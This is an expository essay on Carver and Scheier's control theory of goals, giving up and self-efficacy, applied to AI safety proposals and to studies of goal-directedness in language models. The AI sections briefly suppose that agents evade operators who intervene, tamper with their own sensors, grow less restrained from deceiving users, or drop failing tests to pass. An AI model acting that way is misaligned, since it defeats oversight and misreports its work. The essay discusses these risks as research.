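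In the standard cusp equation, effort settles at a value of *x* for which

*a* + *bx* − *x*³ = 0

Here *a* can stand for confidence and *b* for the importance of the goal. The scales are arbitrary, and negative values of effort (*x*) and confidence (*a*) mean below the midpoint. When *b* is zero or less, each level of confidence has only one level of effort, and effort declines without a jump as confidence falls. When *b* is 3, any confidence between −2 and 2 allows two stable levels of effort, one high and one low. As confidence falls to −2, effort declines gradually to 1. When confidence falls any further, effort drops suddenly to −2. If confidence recovers to 0, effort is still low, at about −1.7, and it jumps back up only when confidence rises above 2.

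This lag, called hysteresis, means that someone who has given up needs more confidence to try again than they would have needed to keep going. It plausibly describes a man who has finally decided that his marriage is over, but it doesn't predict when he will reach that decision, because nobody has an independent way to measure his *a* and *b* on these scales.

In one test of the idea, 60 people competed at an aiming task that got harder and then easier, or the reverse, with rewards for good performance and penalties for bad. Those with little confidence in their ability gave up at a lower level of difficulty, and did not resume until the task had become much easier. Confident people gave up only when the task was very difficult, and resumed at about the same level. Only the less confident group showed the lag. This partly supports the cusp model, which ties the lag to how much a goal matters,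 not to general confidence.

Importance also helps explain why goals high in the hierarchy are hard to abandon. A woman who wants to be considerate can give up on clearing her neighbor's path and do another favor instead. But if she gave up being considerate, she would lose part of her idea of who she is and the reason for many smaller goals. A lower goal can be just as hard to drop when it is the only route to a higher one, as passing a chemistry exam may be for a student who has only ever imagined being a doctor. If the student is sure she will fail but can't let go of the goal, she remains distressed because her progress stays below the criterion. A less demanding goal will help her only if it still satisfies the higher one.

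In his 2018 reply to DeYoung and Krueger, Carver suggested another way to fit giving up into control theory. Someone who turns from a failing goal to a different one may only have changed their priorities. Since people have many goals at once, the first goal would drop in rank without needing a mechanism to switch it off. But this seems to conflict with the claim that falling behind raises a goal's priority, so doubt about succeeding would have to outweigh the bad feeling that falling behind causes. The suggestion could be tested by checking whether people return to the goal once more urgent ones are out of the way, as they should if they have only ranked it lower but not if they have given it up.

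### Can confidence reduce effort?

Carver and Scheier's view that confidence sustains effort agrees with Albert Bandura's research on *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, used control theory to argue that self-efficacy can also reduce effort. Suppose a student wants 80 points on an exam and thinks each hour of study adds 5. If she believes she would get 70 today, she will plan two hours of study. If she believes she would get 75, she will plan only one. If she would actually get 65 today, she will end up with 75 in the first case and 70 in the second, when she is more confident.

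Vancouver and colleagues tested this in 2001 and 2002 with Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colors from feedback on their guesses. People with higher average self-efficacy had better average performance, with a correlation of 0.54, as Bandura would expect. But when the researchers followed the same person from game to game, higher self-efficacy tended to precede worse performance. In one experiment they raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, who then did worse in the next game. Confident players apparently thought less carefully about the feedback and made more logical errors.

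Bandura and Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* that nine meta-analyses and a large body of goal-setting research contradict the idea that belief in one's abilities is self-defeating. Bandura added in 2012 that Mastermind is a guessing game in which one round doesn't build on another. He also argued that the measures of self-efficacy were poor and that Vancouver had not measured the perceived discrepancies that supposedly explained the result.

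In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver answers that players differed consistently in skill, which would be impossible in a game of pure luck. He also answers that a loop can respond to a discrepancy without the person noticing it, which is consistent with control theory but leaves the theory's central variable unobserved. Vancouver also reports that the result depends on how researchers analyze the data and that learning can remove the negative effect. The effect of learning matters because people are learning in many of the situations where Bandura recommends building confidence.

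The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Able people tend to be both confident and successful, so confidence can correlate positively with performance across people even if it lowers each person's own performance. Confidence may also have different effects at different stages. Vancouver found that people with higher self-efficacy were more willing to accept a difficult goal, and that assigning a harder goal improved performance. A student who thinks she is well prepared may aim for 90 points instead of 80, and study more as a result.

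A 2008 study by Vancouver's group supported a model that combines both effects. In this model, people who doubt they can succeed put in no effort. Once they are confident enough to try, their effort jumps to a high level, then declines as further confidence makes the task look easier. The jump resembles Carver and Scheier's divide between persisting and giving up, and the decline resembles coasting.

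To tell the theories apart, an experiment would have to raise and lower the same people's confidence at random, without changing their ability, both before and after they commit to a goal. It would need to record effort as well as performance, and include tasks people can learn and tasks they can't. If higher confidence increased effort even after people had committed to a fixed goal and met no obstacles, Bandura would be right and Vancouver wrong. If it made people accept harder goals but then work less at them, the result would favor Vancouver. Carver and Scheier's theory predicts that confidence will help most when people run into difficulty, so the experiment should also put obstacles in the way of only some participants.

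## What has the theory contributed to accounts of goals in AI?

AI researchers seem to have made very little direct use of the theory. Carver and Scheier discussed artificial agents briefly in their 1998 book, and in 2017 another psychologist used their feedback loop in a proposal for safe AI. Other work on goals in AI contains similar ideas, but they came from elsewhere, often from the cybernetics that Carver and Scheier also drew on.

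### Robots without plans

In *Is Behavior Controlled or Does It Emerge?*, chapter 17 of their book, Carver and Scheier (1998) question their earlier assumption that people form intentions and then carry them out. Their doubts came from robotics, research on movement, and connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Research on movement suggested that coordination can arise from simple parts without a plan, and connectionism suggested that a decision need not come from any one place.

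At MIT, the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the "subsumption architecture" to build mobile robots that could run by themselves for long periods. In this design, layers of simple behaviors link sensors to motors, and some layers can override others. A cleaning robot of this type might have one layer that drives it forward and another that turns it away from walls, while its brushes spin all the time. It would have no reference value for cleanliness, because nothing inside it specifies a clean floor or compares the actual floor with that specification. It may still clean most of a floor, and someone watching might say that it is trying to.

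If human behavior emerges without a plan, goals may be only an observer's description of it. Carver and Scheier (2002), in *Control Processes and Self-Organization as Complementary Principles Underlying Behavior*, answer that people act through both feedback control and self-organization. Order can emerge without a plan inside the parts of a feedback loop, including the input function, the output function and even the reference values. Feedback processes can also emerge this way.

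A woman walking to a shop shows how emergent movement and hierarchical goals could fit together. The rhythm of her stride may emerge from her legs, her weight and the ground, with no program timing each step. But it takes a goal higher in the hierarchy to explain why she sets off for a different shop when she finds the first one closed.

This answer shows that emergence and goals are compatible, but it doesn't show that goals are necessary, since an engineer could make a robot change shops by adding another simple layer instead. The idea that reference values can emerge also bears on Locke's question about where the highest goals come from, but it doesn't explain why one goal emerges rather than another.

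Powers's stricter version of control theory has been used more directly in AI than Carver and Scheier's. *PCT and Beyond* (Moore, 2016) applies it to AI and robotics, especially to machines that communicate. Powers held that behavior is the control of perception, and Moore concludes that, at least for communicating agents, perception is also the simulation of behavior. Roughly, a listener would make sense of speech by simulating how a speaker produces it.

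### A proposal to copy human self-regulation

A common worry about advanced AI is that an agent with the goal of making paperclips would pursue it at the expense of everything else. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), the psychologist Muraven points out that people rarely behave like this, and that we regard those who do, such as addicts, as ill. Muraven therefore suggests giving AI agents the features that keep people balanced.

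He takes the feedback loop from Carver and Scheier's 1981 book, *Attention and Self-Regulation*, and doesn't cite their fuller 1998 account. He also describes a process that monitors the rate of progress, as their second loop does, but credits it only to "researchers". He built no system and ran no tests, so only his reasoning supports the proposal.

The first step is the feedback loop itself, in an agent that learns from experience which actions reduce the discrepancy between its current state and its goal. A weakness of any such loop is that it responds only to what it senses, so a cleaning robot that covers its own camera no longer detects any dirt. Muraven sees a similar danger in people who use drugs to change how they feel. He concludes that an agent's progress signal must be hard to ignore, alter or replace, but he doesn't explain how to build such a signal.

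The second step is the hierarchy, in which designers would specify only a few broad goals at the top and the agent would discover the lower ones by exploring. If one route failed, it would look for another, like someone who calls a second friend when the first doesn't answer. This makes an agent resourceful, but much of the danger lies in the lower goals it discovers. An agent with the top-level goal of keeping people safe might find that locking them indoors achieves it. If its operators intervened, the same persistence could lead it to look for a way around them.

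Muraven's third step is to give the agent several top-level goals that conflict, so that none of them can take over. Conflict alone doesn't prevent one goal from taking over. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two goals, and earns 2 points for each hour on the first and 1 for each hour on the second. If it maximizes its points, it will spend all 10 hours on the first.

Suppose instead that each goal has a reference value of 6 hours' work, and the agent minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. It will spend 5 hours on each. Even if the first discrepancy counts double, the split is only about 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes. The agent divides its time fairly evenly because each goal has a limit and large discrepancies count for more than small ones.

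This suggests that the reference value is more useful against the paperclip problem than the conflict Muraven emphasizes. An agent with a reference value of 1,000 paperclips has no reason to make more once it has them. It would still replace any that someone took away, as a thermostat reheats a room, and might go to great lengths to protect its stock. An agent that worked like the TOTE of Miller and colleagues would stop for good after reaching 1,000.

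Conflict between goals also doesn't make any of them good. A system that balances advertising clicks against running costs may avoid both extremes and still serve its users badly. Muraven expects competition among goals to correct a badly specified one in the long run, but competition only limits how much time the agent spends on it. He adds that treatment helps restore balance when self-regulation fails in people. Treatment comes from outside the person, and an AI agent would need an equivalent outside correction.

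The last step is *goal fatigue*. The longer the agent suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression becomes, until the agent switches to one of them even while making good progress on its current goal. Disengagement, as Carver and Scheier describe it, wouldn't have this effect, because it depends on doubt about succeeding, which an agent that is good at making paperclips has no reason to feel. Coasting comes closer, since an agent ahead of its criterion would ease off. But Muraven also wants the criterion to adjust after repeated success, which would soon end the coasting.

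Muraven bases goal fatigue on *ego depletion*, a theory he helped develop. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so resisting one temptation leaves people less able to resist the next. The evidence for this theory is disputed. In 2016, a team led by Martin Hagger repeated a depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. If depletion is that weak, it probably isn't what keeps people from pursuing one goal forever.

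Engineers could still build fatigue into an agent, whether or not people work that way. The harder problem is that fatigue would weaken the suppression of harmful goals as well as useful ones. The longer an agent held back from deceiving its users, the harder holding back would become. In Muraven's account, rewards or the importance of a goal can also override fatigue for a while, which could exempt the goals most likely to take over from its effects. He notes that even heroin users stop for a time to do other things, but such pauses don't end an addiction.

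### Looking for goals in language models

Muraven assumes that designers decide what an agent's goals are. Researchers who study existing language models have to find out to what extent a model pursues a goal, and whether anything inside it represents one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) address the first question in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where they define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They cite Locke's work on goal setting, but not Carver and Scheier or Powers.

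To calculate the score, Everitt and colleagues subtract what random actions would achieve from the model's performance. They then divide the result by the difference between what the model could achieve with full use of its capabilities and what random actions would achieve. Suppose random actions produce a tower 15 cm high, and a model that could build an 18 cm tower builds a 17 cm one. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its capabilities, which they estimate by testing it on each part of the task separately.

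In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block's height contained random error, so a model could get a better estimate by measuring repeatedly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once before building its towers.

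In terms of the feedback loop, a model may score low because it has a loose standard of accuracy, corrects its errors weakly, or has a competing goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given models such goals, which their score doesn't measure.

The thermostat from the start of this account shows why performance alone can't separate a loose standard from weak correction. With a setting of 20 degrees and a correction strength of 9, a room that would be 10 degrees without heating settles at 19. A setting of 19.1 and a strength of 99 give almost the same result. But if the weather changes and the unheated temperature drops to 0, the first room falls to 18 degrees and the second only to 18.9.

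A model's response to disturbances is therefore better evidence of a reference value than its score in undisturbed conditions. In one of the tasks, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high, so they made nearly full use of their capabilities. A discrepancy-reducing loop would produce this kind of result, but to establish that a model has one, researchers would have to show that its corrections match particular disturbances.

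Another test resembles research on giving up. A tower of blocks collapsed partway through construction, and the model could rebuild it or quit. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to persist more. But the test didn't measure whether the models expected to succeed. If a model's output showed that it expected the tower to fall again, quitting might be sensible disengagement rather than a sign of a weak goal.

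Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behavior and its internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their survey of earlier work covers philosophy, economics and machine learning, but not Carver and Scheier. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through simulated grids toward a goal square, and trained classifiers called probes to reconstruct each grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares. Its top prediction for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

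The reconstructed grids also explained many of the model's mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. The model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map, and a purely behavioral test would count those moves as failures.

In a feedback loop, the model's position would be the sensed condition and the goal square would supply the reference value. But a model can represent a place without aiming for it, as it does with walls. To check whether the probe detects an aim, researchers could instruct the model to avoid the goal square. If the probe still found the square just as easily, it would be detecting only the square's location.

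The best evidence would come from changing the goal inside the model and seeing it head somewhere else, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the room's temperature. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from grids where the goal or the agent was in another place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, at certain points in the text. Replacing it in single layers, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The experiments therefore did not find a separate part of the model that works like the dial.

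In grids where a key served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could call this behavior a distraction or a second goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement can settle such questions objectively. A mouse that runs toward some cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may take the same route in each case. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. On their view, evidence of a reference value would mean that a feedback model predicts the system well in a particular setting.

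Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether classifiers could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They also cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task without needing to represent the particular goal. This resembles Carver and Scheier's second loop, although that loop monitors how fast progress is being made rather than how much has been made.

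Their point about behavior is sound, but experiments can narrow down the possible goals. In Powers's test, an experimenter would vary the conditions, for example by feeding the mouse first or replacing the cheese with grain, to see which changes the mouse acts against. The test can only compare goals that somebody has thought of.

The experiment with networks supports their conclusion less strongly. Different networks may store the same task differently, but activity within a single network could still carry information about its goal. A thermostat also has a physical setting regardless of what theory an observer holds, so at least some reference values are more than a way of describing a system.

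### Revising a goal when correction keeps failing

Language-model agents that work through hundreds of steps also need a way to deal with goals they can't reach. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose basing the design of such agents on cybernetics, an approach they call "agent cybernetics". Their basic equation is the one for a proportional thermostat. They don't cite Carver and Scheier, but they draw on one of the same sources, Wiener, and on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

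A coding agent can receive the results of a failed test and then produce the same plan again. The agent has the feedback but doesn't change its output in response, so the feedback loop is open. An agent can also drift from its goal, as when a research agent that should study the theoretical limits of language models gradually turns to comparing prompts. Each step seems reasonable, but the agent ends up abandoning the original question.

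One proposal for AI agents draws on Ashby's idea of *ultrastability*, which combines two loops. A fast inner loop keeps conditions within set limits, and a slow outer loop changes those limits if the inner loop keeps failing. In a coding agent, the inner loop would restate the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, with lists of what is complete, pending and failing. If the list of failures didn't shrink after a set number of checks, the outer loop would reformulate the goal, divide it into new subgoals, or ask a human.

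Revising a goal after a set number of failed checks resembles what Carver and Scheier call limited disengagement, but in their account the decision depends on expectancy, which draws on memory as well as recent progress. An agent that only counted failed checks would revise its goal at the same point whether or not it had solved similar problems before. However, a count is easier to build and test than the confidence and importance variables in their cusp model.

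An agent that can revise its goal can also make its work easier by dropping the difficult parts. A coding agent, for example, might decide that a failing test was never necessary. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring evidence for a change and, for research agents, explicit confirmation before they adopt a new question. When the agent asks a human, that person acts as a higher loop and sets the reference value. This fits the theory's goal hierarchy, because a new goal is an improvement only if it still serves the higher one.

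The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments on whether the two loops work. Wang and colleagues say agent developers increasingly recognize the need to keep goals stable, but that the outer loop remains largely unimplemented. An experiment could give agents a mix of difficult and impossible tasks and compare giving up after a fixed number of failures with a rule that also uses the agents' record on similar tasks. The better rule would lead agents to abandon more of the impossible tasks without abandoning more of the difficult ones.

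In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to people who live with AI. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense requires a goal hierarchy and a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which they take from cybernetics, control theory and management research. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if a system distorts the information they use to judge their progress. Chin and colleagues also say people lose control when they can't change a goal that has stopped working, or when they give up at the first failure.
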